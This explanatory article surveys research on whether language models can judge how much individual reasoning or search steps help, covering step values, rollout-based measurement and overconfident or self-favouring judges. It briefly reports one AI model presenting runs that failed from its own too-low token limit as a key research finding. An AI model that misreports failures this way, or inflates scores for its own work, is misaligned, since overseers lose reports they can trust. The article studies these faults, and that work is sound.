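# Can language models reliably judge incremental improvement in multi-step reasoning?

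## What is a model asked to do when it judges whether a step helped?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work through long problems in steps. A model writes a line of algebra, runs a search or edits a file, then looks at the result and continues. Developers often use a separate call to a model, frequently the same one with different instructions, to evaluate the work. A model in this role is called a judge. It is usually called a critic when its evaluations guide an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a search engine) that is still working.

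Critic models now guide long stretches of unattended work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the /goal command has a separate model read the transcript after every turn. If that model returns "not yet met", the agent starts another turn without handing control back to the user. Nobody checks each verdict, so a mistaken one directly affects what the agent does next.

In an invented example, an agent with a search tool is asked, "What is the birthplace of the architect of the Skarvey Lighthouse?" The agent must find the architect before it can find the birthplace. It searches for the lighthouse's architect and finds a page naming Ida Venn. It then rewords the query and gets the same page. Finally, it searches for "Ida Venn born" and finds a biography of a different Ida Venn, a painter from the town of Molden.

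Each search, together with what it returns, is one step. The question and all the steps taken so far make up the prefix, which is all the information the agent has when it chooses its next step. From any prefix, the agent can try several different searches, and then several more from each of those. This produces a search tree in which each node is a prefix and each branch adds one step. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds such trees for questions of this kind, using one model both to propose the searches and to score them. Trees quickly outgrow any computation budget, so the system has to prune them, which means abandoning some partial lines of work so that no more computation goes into them.

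### Value and change in value

The value of a prefix, written V(prefix), is the probability that a given model, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, call the same quantity recoverability. The change in value is what a step adds or takes away:

A = V(after) − V(before)

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, A is called the step's advantage. The numbers for the lighthouse question might look like this.

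| Point in the work | V | A |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.30 | |
| After the useful search (names the architect) | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| After the redundant search (same page again) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| After the misleading search (finds the painter) | 0.25 | −0.35 |

These figures are made up. For a real agent, researchers have to estimate them by continuing its run many times from each point, and the estimates are noisy. The last value is 0.25 rather than zero because the agent may still notice that painters seldom design lighthouses. The redundant search gets 0.00 on the assumption that searches are unlimited. Under the tightest budget that Li and colleagues set, an agent has five tool calls, so a repeated search would use up a fifth of them and probably lower V a little.

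Over a complete attempt, the changes in value sum to the final outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the starting value. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) gives this result for single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and the same arithmetic holds for whole steps. The changes total −0.30 if the agent now answers "Molden" and +0.70 if it spots the mix-up and goes on to the right town. So a judge that gives a positive change to every step of a failed attempt must have made a mistake, and we can know this without measuring any values.

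The size of the changes is also limited. *BRIAR* (2026), a paper on trees of reasoning steps, treats the values along a path as a martingale, meaning a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value. The squared changes, added up along a path and averaged over all the paths the model might take, therefore equal V(1 − V) at the starting point, which is never more than a quarter. For the lighthouse question that is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Over three or four searches, this allows large changes. Over a hundred steps, it allows a typical change of about 0.05, unless a few steps account for nearly all the change. Either way, most of the steps a judge sees in long work will have barely shifted the odds.

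The value of a prefix also depends on which model continues from it. An agent that always opens two biographies before answering would lose very little from the painter's page. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Rewarding Progress*, which argues that a step should earn reward for progress and not for correctness. They had to choose whose success rate to measure. A very capable model can succeed from almost any prefix and a very weak one fails from almost any, so in both cases good and bad steps alike change the success rate by close to zero.

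### Four ways of asking

A transcript doesn't show V, so the developer has to ask the judge a question. There are four common ways to do this.

| Way of asking | One-line prompt | Accurate reply for the misleading search |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | "From 0 to 100, how likely is a correct final answer from here?" | 25 |
| Two absolute scores, subtracted | The same prompt twice, for the work before the search and the work after it | 25 − 60 = −35 |
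| Direct change score | "From −100 to +100, how much did the last search change the chance of a correct final answer?" | −35 |
| Side-by-side comparison | "Here are three possible next searches with their results. Which gives the best chance of a correct final answer?" | One of the other two |

A perfect judge would give the same answer whether it scored the reasoning before and after a step and subtracted, or scored the change directly. The tasks differ for a real judge because subtraction requires two estimates, each with its own error, while scoring the change directly requires the judge to reconstruct how things stood before the step and compare.

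*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on mathematical reasoning. For subtraction, the judge estimates what share of continuations would end at a given answer once the step is in place, and a program takes the difference between the estimates for neighbouring steps. For the direct version, the judge returns a number from −1 to 1 after being told that most steps are routine and that the extremes are for steps that settle the outcome on their own. The answer used is the one the model originally gave, right or wrong, so the main measure is a step's influence on the model's own conclusion and only sometimes its influence on success. The judge also reads the whole response, including everything the model wrote after the step, which a critic steering a live agent cannot do.

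The change score that Li and colleagues use is not an estimate of A alone. Their critic receives the previous score, on a scale of 1 to 10, and returns only a whole number between −4 and +4, which the program adds to that score. They chose this form because models tend to rate their own work too highly. But they also instruct the critic to give −1 or lower when a step brings no meaningful gain. The redundant search should therefore score −1 at best, although its true change is zero when searching carries no penalty. The lower score may be a sensible penalty for wasted effort.

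In a side-by-side comparison, the model judges which candidate is better without giving any of them a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trained judges, recommends this when relative quality matters more than an absolute score, and recommends scoring candidates separately when each needs its own number. An agent often needs such a number to decide whether to give up on a branch.

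### Better than before, or better than the alternatives?

Go back to the moment just before the misleading search, when V stood at 0.60, and suppose the model chooses among three next searches.

| Next search | How often the model picks it | V after | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ida Venn architect born" (finds the right biography) | 50% | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| "Skarvey Lighthouse history" (finds a page crediting somebody else) | 20% | 0.50 | −0.10 |
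| "Ida Venn born" (finds the painter) | 30% | 0.25 | −0.35 |

If the agent compares the history search with the painter search, a good judge will correctly prefer the history search, even though it leaves the agent worse off than before. A step that loses the comparison can just as easily be a large improvement. Once the agent is stuck with the painter's page and V has fallen to 0.25, two new candidates might raise V to 0.80 and 0.70. The second candidate loses but still raises V by 0.45, and a system that treats every losing step as unhelpful will discard it.

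The two questions are connected. When the changes in the table are weighted by how often the model makes each choice, they cancel (0.125 − 0.020 − 0.105 = 0). This holds for any numbers, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a short proof, which rests on the fact that the value of a prefix is already the average over the model's own next moves. So a few sampled candidates may all improve on the past, but the model's whole range of likely moves cannot. Du and colleagues show that the gap between a step and the average of the other options equals A divided by the chance that the model does something else. For the painter search, that is −0.35 / 0.70 = −0.50, which is also the difference between the value it leads to, 0.25, and the average for the other two options, 0.75. A step that beats the model's average alternative has therefore also improved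 on the past, though a step that beats one or two particular rivals may not have.

Xiong and colleagues, who train a model to reject its own bad steps, want the judge to compare candidate steps that follow the same prefix. A judge can do well on ordinary tests by telling easy problems from hard ones, or by noticing that an attempt already contains several errors, but neither skill helps it choose between two searches that follow the same prefix. They require the steps the judge accepts to have a higher average value than the steps the model would have sampled without the judge.

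When candidate steps extend different prefixes, ranking them by absolute value can favor a step that did harm over one that helped. Setlur and colleagues give an example from beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes after each round and prunes the rest. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. Ranking by absolute value keeps the first and prunes the second. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many attempts the agent has left. With only one, the higher value is the right choice. With more, the branch that gained 0.20 may be worth exploring further, so Setlur and colleagues score steps by adding progress to value.

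### Correctness, prospects and progress

People who write about judging steps often confuse three tasks: finding an error in a step, predicting whether the work will eventually succeed, and measuring how much a step changed the chance of success. The term "process reward model" adds to the confusion. It refers to a trained judge that scores each step of a solution, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the literature uses it both for models of step correctness and for models of eventual success.

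*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so the label applies to the prefix, and the judge's job is to find the earliest prefix that contains a mistake. Every longer prefix then also counts as wrong, whereas value can fall and later recover.

*DenoiseRL* (2026) gives an example of a model recovering from an error. In a puzzle about the chance that two people who quit a group come from the same tribe, the prefix contains a false statement about the probability that a particular person leaves. The model then switches to counting pairs and reaches the correct answer, 7/15. A judge asked to find errors should flag that prefix, though a judge asked to predict success could reasonably have rated it likely to succeed. Some developers want such errors flagged even when the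 model recovers. Under the judge prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step counts as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even if the final answer is right.

An attempt that ends in failure can also have a good chance of success for many steps. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American school mathematics contest, at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue sixteen times from each. In the solutions it plots, continuations from the early points often reached the right answer, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Labelling every step of a failed attempt as bad would therefore mislabel many sound steps.

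Correct steps, such as the redundant search or a restatement of the question, can add nothing. Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a logical expression that it can solve from any point. Working out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but the step's change in value is zero because the model would have reached the answer anyway. They also found two passages of self-checking in a single geometry solution that look equally important. One did not change the model's chance of reaching its correct answer, while the other, which exposed a sign error in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

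One response is to have the judge sort correct steps by what they contribute. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), the judge separates useful steps from mechanical ones (correct steps that only carry out a computation) and from needless backtracking on sound work. The training reward deducts 0.05 for a mechanical step, 0.25 for needless backtracking and 0.40 for invalid reasoning. The judge still assigns these labels by reading the steps, and no one has measured whether a given "useful" step changed the odds of reaching a correct answer.

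Other work infers correctness from progress. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) subtracts a model's score at the end of the previous step from its score at the end of the current one, and uses the difference to label the current step correct or wrong. That can work where mistakes reliably lower the score, as they often do in mathematics. It would fail on the lighthouse agent's misleading search, which contains no error, since the query is reasonable and the biography is accurate about the painter. The mistake comes only later, if the agent takes the painter for the architect. A judge looking for false statements would therefore accept the search, even though it is the most damaging of the three steps.

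Li and colleagues prompt their critic to combine four judgments into one number: whether the observations are correct, how much new information the step brought, how complete the evidence for a full answer now is, and whether the gain was worth the effort. If the critic returns −1 for a search, the agent cannot tell from the score whether the search found something false, found nothing new, or took too much effort for what it found.

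## How can anyone know how much a step really helped?

To measure a step's real change in value, researchers cut the run just before the step, sample complete continuations (rollouts), and calculate the fraction that reach the correct answer. Then they do the same from just after the step and subtract the first success rate from the second. If 5 of 16 rollouts succeed before the search that finds the architect's name and 10 of 16 succeed after it, the estimated change in value is 10/16 − 5/16, or about +0.31.

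The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the step looks sensible, so researchers can use it to check a judge. But each rollout's outcome is partly luck, and averaging out the luck takes surprisingly many rollouts.

### How many rollouts one step needs

If each rollout has an independent probability p of being correct, the success rate measured over n rollouts typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. This error is largest near a 50% success rate, where p(1 − p) is a quarter. Subtracting one measured rate from another combines their errors, so if both rates are near 50% and each comes from n rollouts, their difference has a standard error of about √(1/(2n)).

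By the usual convention, a difference counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which pure chance manages 5% of the time. To clear that bar in 80% of attempts (80% power), the true change d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting d = 2.80 × √(1/(2n)) and solving for n gives the number of rollouts needed on each side of the step:

n ≈ 3.92 / d²

| True change in value | Rollouts per side, near 50% success |
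|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.28 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 392 |
| 0.05 | about 1,600 |

Du and colleagues calculate the figures for 0.28 and 0.10, and Xiong and colleagues calculate the one for 0.05. The same number of rollouts can detect a smaller change when the success rate is further from 50%. At a 10% success rate, for example, 50 rollouts per side can detect a change of about 0.17.

The lighthouse agent's misleading search, at −0.35, would need about 32 rollouts per side. That is feasible, but the step is unusually damaging. In a run of a hundred steps, where a typical change is nearer 0.05, measuring every step would take about 160,000 complete continuations, even with each prefix serving as both the "after" of one step and the "before" of the next. Because steps share prefixes, a lucky batch of rollouts from one prefix makes the step before it look helpful and the step after it look harmful,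 even if neither had any effect.

In practice, researchers use far fewer rollouts. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 8 per step. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; a different Xiong from the author of the step-rejection paper) uses 16. Labelling its solutions to 40,000 mathematics problems still took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, even though the solutions averaged fewer than seven steps. With 1,600 rollouts per step, the same job would take nearly four years.

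Under one of the labelling rules in *STEPWISER*, a step is good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts succeed before a step and 6 of 16 after it. The ratio is 0.75, so the step is labelled bad, but chance alone often produces a gap of two rollouts. Labels this noisy can still help train a judge, because many of the errors average out over a large training set, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a judge was right about a particular step.

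A small number of rollouts is more informative when the question is broader. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scores whole candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and 8 rollouts bring the average error below 0.05, taking 64 rollouts as the reference. That may be accurate enough to rank whole solutions, but an error of 0.05 can be as large as the change a single step makes. Averaging over tasks also helps. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) treats a difference of 0.035 between two versions of an agent system as detectable after four rollouts, because each score is an average over dozens of tasks. A developer can therefore know that an agent has improved overall without knowing which of its steps helped.

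### Small losses that add up

Xiong and colleagues measured how often 16 rollouts per side are enough to tell a change between neighbouring prefixes apart from noise. They used three open models on five sets of contest mathematics problems.

| Model | Average size of measured change | Share of changes resolved | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.215 | 24.0% | 19.2 to 28.2% |
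| gpt-oss-20b | 0.140 | 18.7% | 2.9 to 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.051 | 2.3% | 0.0 to 9.2% |

At best, then, three in four changes were too small or too noisy to show whether the step had helped. The average sizes of the changes include noise. Two batches of 16 rollouts from the same prefix, at 50% success, would differ by about 0.14 on average. The steps were also long, by default up to 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Shorter steps would usually produce smaller changes, and even fewer of them would be clear.

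Damage is easier to detect once it has accumulated over many paragraphs. Xiong and colleagues measured one Qwen3-14B run paragraph by paragraph, and its estimated value fell from 0.891 to 0.188, with some temporary rises. No single change between neighbouring paragraphs could be distinguished from sampling noise. The average change was about −0.05, and the figure of 1,600 rollouts is for detecting a change of that size. By the same formula, about eight rollouts at each end would be enough to detect the total loss of 0.70.

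So it is much easier to establish that a run has gone wrong than to say where. Xiong's group therefore bases its step-rejection method on the first point at which the total loss since the start is clearly too large. The step at that point is not necessarily the main cause, because it may have added only the last 0.05 to a loss that had built up over a dozen earlier steps.

### Pooling neighbouring prefixes

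Du and colleagues use a different statistical approach to try to estimate the effect of individual steps. They ran 50 rollouts from every prefix, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems. Comparing two prefixes with 50 rollouts each reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more, so they also use evidence from neighbouring prefixes. To do this, they assume that value stays flat, jumps at some step, and then stays flat again.

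Suppose the true value is 0.60 for 25 steps and 0.70 for the next 25. If we compare only the two prefixes on either side of the jump, the standard error is about 0.095, so we can't distinguish a jump of 0.10 from noise. If we pool the rollouts within each stretch, we have 1,250 on each side, and the standard error drops to about 0.019, which is small enough to detect the jump clearly.

Their procedure has three parts:

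1. An algorithm for finding changepoints divides the run into flat stretches. It pays a penalty for every extra boundary, which the researchers set so that at most 2% of simulated runs with no change at all would get one.
2. A boundary survives only if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump is larger than 0.1.
3. The data must also pin the jump to a single step. Otherwise the researchers discard it.

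Of 17,310 boundaries that the algorithm found, 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 passed both. Du and colleagues call these steps consequential.

To check the labels, they randomly split the 50 rollouts in half, selected steps using one half and retested them on the other. Between 97 and 99% of the selected steps passed again, compared with only 10 to 36% when they tested each step separately against its neighbour. The separate tests also exaggerated the effects, which shrank to 15 to 59% of their original size on the other half. With hundreds of steps in a run, some will look important by chance, and a test that selects the most extreme steps will mostly select those.

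The method depends on value moving in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a gradual climb or fall spread over five steps, the procedure attributed the whole change to one step in 81% of cases. They estimate that between 4 and 13% of real runs contain a gradual change like this, with the highest share among models that reason at length before answering. The Qwen3-14B run whose value slid from 0.891 to 0.188 may be one of these, or it may contain a jump that went undetected because there were too few rollouts.

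### Why so few steps pass

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its extended "thinking" mode off, about 2% of steps are consequential for the model's own final answer (1.8% on the main test set and 2.3% on another). With thinking on, the share is about 0.5%. Steps that changed the chance of a correct answer are rarer. With thinking off, there were 800 of them, compared with 2,425 that were consequential for the final answer.

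The other 98% may still have had an effect. The definition excludes changes below 0.1, and the procedure detects only about half of jumps of 0.15, though it detects 96% of jumps of 0.3. A run could improve through twenty small steps without any of them being labeled.

Still, many steps are probably dispensable to the model that wrote them. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the same idea often reappears later. If the model would have had the idea anyway, writing it down earlier changes little. On many problems, success is also likely before the reasoning begins, which leaves little room for a step to help. In measurements by Du and colleagues, the share of responses that were likely to succeed at every step rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on.

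Another way to measure a step's importance is to ask what would have happened if the model had written something else. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares rollouts that keep a sentence with rollouts that replace it with one of a different meaning, and measures how much the distribution of final answers changes. Sentences in which the model plans or expresses doubt score higher on this measure than sentences in which it calculates. Du and colleagues object that the measure shows the size of the change but not whether it was towards the right answer or away from it. The measure is also unstable when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence, since there are few alternatives to compare. A critic deciding whether a step helped needs the direction, so change in value is the better standard here.

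### How to score a judge when most steps change little

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, of which 20 are consequential. A judge that always answers "no real change" is right 98% of the time. A second judge flags 40 steps, 10 of which are consequential. It has raised 30 false alarms and missed 10 consequential steps, so its accuracy is only 96%, even though it found half of the consequential steps and the first judge found none.

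Two other measures describe the second judge better. Precision is the share of its flags that are right (10 of 40, or 25%), and recall is the share of consequential steps it found (10 of 20, or 50%). Du and colleagues rank steps by the judge's scores and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about 0.02 here, which is the share of consequential steps. Du and colleagues also report precision among the top 0.5% of steps, which is more relevant to someone who only has time to inspect a few.

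An imbalance between good and bad labels can also spoil a judge's training. In *STEPWISER*, one labelling rule marked about 70% of steps as good, so judges could get most of their reward by approving nearly every step. The researchers had to discard surplus good examples until the two labels were equally common.

A perfect score is out of reach in any case, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some of them are wrong. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score that a very good judge could expect against imperfect labels. Du and colleagues use half of the rollouts to play the part of the judge and score them against labels from the other half. This gives about 0.6 for the model without thinking and about 0.3 with it. A judge that scored 0.3 would look poor in the first case and excellent in the second. (The best off-the-shelf judge they tried came in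 about nine times below the ceiling on the main test set.)

This kind of ceiling is a little too low because half of the rollouts give a noisier estimate than all of them. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's answers, corrects for the same problem with a standard formula. If two halves of the data correlate at r, the full set has an estimated reliability of 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.50, the paper's average on the hardest benchmark, becomes 0.67. Du and colleagues report both a cautious ceiling and a more generous one, and a good judge could beat the cautious one.

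Even these measures can reward a judge that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. Suppose an easy problem has two candidate steps that lead to values of 0.95 and 0.90, and a hard problem has two that lead to 0.20 and 0.10. If a judge gives both easy candidates 9 out of 10 and both hard ones 2, its scores separate high values from low ones perfectly across the four steps, but they don't help an agent choose between the two candidates for the hard problem.

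The same-prefix comparisons that Xiong and colleagues call for close this loophole. One of their measures, value lift, is the average value of the steps the judge accepts minus the average value of all the steps the model would have proposed. For example, the lighthouse agent could make three searches when V was 0.60. If a judge rejects only the painter search, the remaining candidates have an average value of 0.75, so the judge's lift is 0.15. A judge that rejects searches at random has an expected lift of zero.

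Bad candidates can also be scarce within a single prefix. Xiong's group sampled 27 usable candidates from one prefix and ran 16 rollouts from each. The median value was 0.938, and only two were at or below 0.5. A test of this kind needs many candidates to include enough bad ones to reveal a judge's errors.

Whether an agent gets better results when it uses the judge is worth knowing, but it doesn't directly test whether the judge can tell how much each step helped. *DRACO* (2026), which uses a judge to distribute credit among an agent's steps during training, acknowledges that crediting the wrong steps can still improve the agent and that crediting the right ones can fail to improve it.

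### What rollouts cannot settle

Because a step's value depends on which model continues the work, an estimate from one model's rollouts may not hold for another. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave four weaker models the same partial reasoning from a stronger one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on knowledge, the weaker models' accuracy differed from the start and through much of the reasoning. On problems from AIME, the school mathematics contest, they did almost equally well when they had to answer at once, because they were mostly copying. In 94.5% of the successful cases, a model first got the answer right only after the text had stated it. When the models could continue reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the text, and in one example the models first reached the right answer at different points.

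This matters to anyone who wants to save money by running rollouts on a cheap model and applying the results to an expensive agent. It also means labels may go out of date when a developer upgrades the agent, because a step that would have made the old model fail may be harmless to the new one.

More rollouts also won't make a step's value a measure of its correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tests the common shortcut of counting a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds. Across seven models used to produce the rollouts, these labels agreed with human labels only 61 to 67% of the time. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Ding and colleagues find errors in both directions. On problems that a model rarely solves, its rollouts fail even from correct steps,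 while a capable model often fixes a mistake later, so the faulty step is labelled correct. These are errors only if a step's value is taken to measure whether the reasoning is correct.

Even restarting an agent from the middle of a task is hard. A prefix of mathematical reasoning is only text, but an agent may have edited files, left programs running or changed the state of an application. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on a sandbox that can save its full state and restore it so that the same actions have the same range of outcomes. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that copying the files misses the memory of running programs, and that replaying earlier actions may produce different results. Restoring a local copy also doesn't undo effects on outside services. Researchers could rerun the lighthouse agent's searches fairly safely, but they could not sample fifty continuations from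 the moment before an agent emails a customer unless they simulated the customer.

The largest gap is open-ended work, such as a research report or a design proposal, which has no answer key for scoring rollouts. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* partly avoids this problem in mathematics by judging a solution on downstream performance, but something downstream still has to be checkable. The more common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to the finished work. Rollouts then estimate the agent's chance of satisfying that judge, so any bias in the judge carries over into the estimated values. *DRACO* acknowledges that a judge can be consistent but systematically wrong, and that its own experiments cannot detect this. Finding out whether the criteria describe good work would take human raters.

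## Why do models score their own work too highly?

When researchers compare a judge's scores with real success rates, the scores are usually too high. People often call this overconfidence, but they use the same word when a judge favours its own work or ranks work in the wrong order, and each of these faults causes different problems.

Suppose an agent system has three unfinished branches of work on the lighthouse question. The model that scores them also wrote A and B, and another model wrote C. The system drops any branch that scores below 0.40, then continues with the highest scorer. The first row of this invented example gives each branch's true chance of success.

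| Judge | A (own work) | B (own work) | C (another model's) | Drops | Continues with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A | C |
| Scores everything too high | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | nothing | C |
| Favours its own work | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 | nothing | B |
| Gets the order wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B | A |

Uniformly inflated scores make the fixed threshold useless but don't change the ranking. A developer can correct them using records of past runs. If branches that scored 0.85 succeeded 30% of the time, the system can treat 0.85 as 0.30. This correction can't fix a wrong order, which makes both the threshold and the ranking unreliable. Favouritism distorts the ranking only when the system compares work from different authors. If one model wrote every branch, an equal bonus for each raises all the scores without changing their order.

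Inflated scores can still damage a ranking if they are too close together. Branches A and B truly differ by 0.20, but their inflated scores differ by only 0.05. A judge that answers in whole numbers out of ten could easily give both a 9. Subtracting inflated scores also understates progress, because a step that raised the true chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50 would seem to have added only 0.05. To get around inflated scores, Li and colleagues ask their critic to estimate the change directly.

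### How far predictions exceed results

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on changes to real software. The changes average about 107 lines across four files. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could browse the code but not run tests.

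| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. These reviewers were therefore far too optimistic and close to guessing about which patches would work. The evidence for the second finding is weaker, since 100 tasks leave wide margins of error (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT).

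The overall level of the predictions is easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues refitted GPT's predictions to the actual results, the average gap between predicted and observed success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the original predictions barely separated good patches from bad ones, the corrected predictions all stay close to 35%. They would be accurate on average but almost useless for choosing which patch to drop.

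The estimates models made partway through their runs are more worrying for a critic that steers a live agent. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was below the actual success rate. GPT's and Gemini's estimates also fell. Average confidence never differed by more than 5 percentage points between successful and failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. A critic that stopped runs below 30% would have kept the typical Claude run at the halfway point and dropped it soon afterwards, whether or not it was going to succeed. So developers can't assume that subtracting a constant will correct the inflation.

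Models also overrate work that isn't theirs. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters grade how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The passages came from 2019 and 2020 test collections, which are older than the models, so no judge was grading its own writing. The models graded higher than the human assessors in 45 to 67% of cases and lower in 5 to 12%. They mostly rated irrelevant passages as slightly or fairly relevant, and seldom gave them top marks. A critic with that habit would rarely reject a useless search result.

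In a second test, the judges chose between two passages with different human grades and saw each pair in both orders. In 24 to 45% of pairs, they changed their choice when the order changed. When they chose the same passage both times, they were right in 85 to 93% of cases. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were almost useless for detecting mistakes. In the 2019 collection, Gemma's average probability was 0.979 for correct choices and 0.963 for incorrect ones.

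### Favouritism or fair preference?

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study of favouritism, had models score news summaries, including their own, from one to five. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, try to separate the two with human ratings. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three people rate each answer, and had the same nine models judge them all. In simplified form, their equation is:

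judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own work

With a slope of 0.8, a bonus of 0.25 and zero leniency, a judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40 when people rate both at 0.5. A second bonus applies to work by other models from the same developer.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own work a bonus, two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two good models, but far smaller than the gaps of 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge rewards a style that people don't care about, and happens to write in that style, their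 equation counts this as favouritism. They checked whether length had this effect, and it made almost no difference.

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can test judges without human ratings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The 86% matters more here because a critic is meant to catch the agent's mistakes.

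Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ask whether such a judge favours its own work or can't tell which answer is right. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how strongly it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They count only the difference between the two measurements as favouritism, because the judge didn't write the replacement.

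Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared under this test. In mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 28%, but none of that counted as favouritism. Some large judges still showed a clear bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54%, which was 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although this result rests on only 20 questions. On general knowledge, the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points. More capable judges are therefore not necessarily fairer, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports the same conclusion from a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues.

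This control shows that many judges aren't biased toward their own work, but it doesn't make their verdicts more accurate. If a critic keeps a bad branch, the agent wastes the same amount of computation whether the critic favored the model that wrote the branch or misjudged it for some other reason.

### What might cause it

The explanation with the most experimental support is that whatever led the model into a mistake also stops it from noticing the mistake. If the lighthouse agent takes the painter for the architect, a critic built on the same model may well misread the biography in the same way and score the branch highly. Asking that critic again won't help if it misreads the page every time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a real example from tests of AI models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an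 experiment so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, so a critic would still have faults to find in their work.

Chen and colleagues found that models which solve more problems also judge answers more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three subjects. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues fits this finding, because judges did badly on questions they had failed, whoever wrote the wrong answer. The control also suggests that the judge need not have made the same mistake, since results were similar when the researchers used only replacement answers that matched the judge's own wrong answer. Much of the blind spot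 may arise because the question is too hard for the judge.

Being unable to tell good work from bad doesn't by itself explain why models score their own work too highly, so there must be another cause. A reviewer that knew it couldn't tell good patches from bad ones could answer 35% every time and be right on average.

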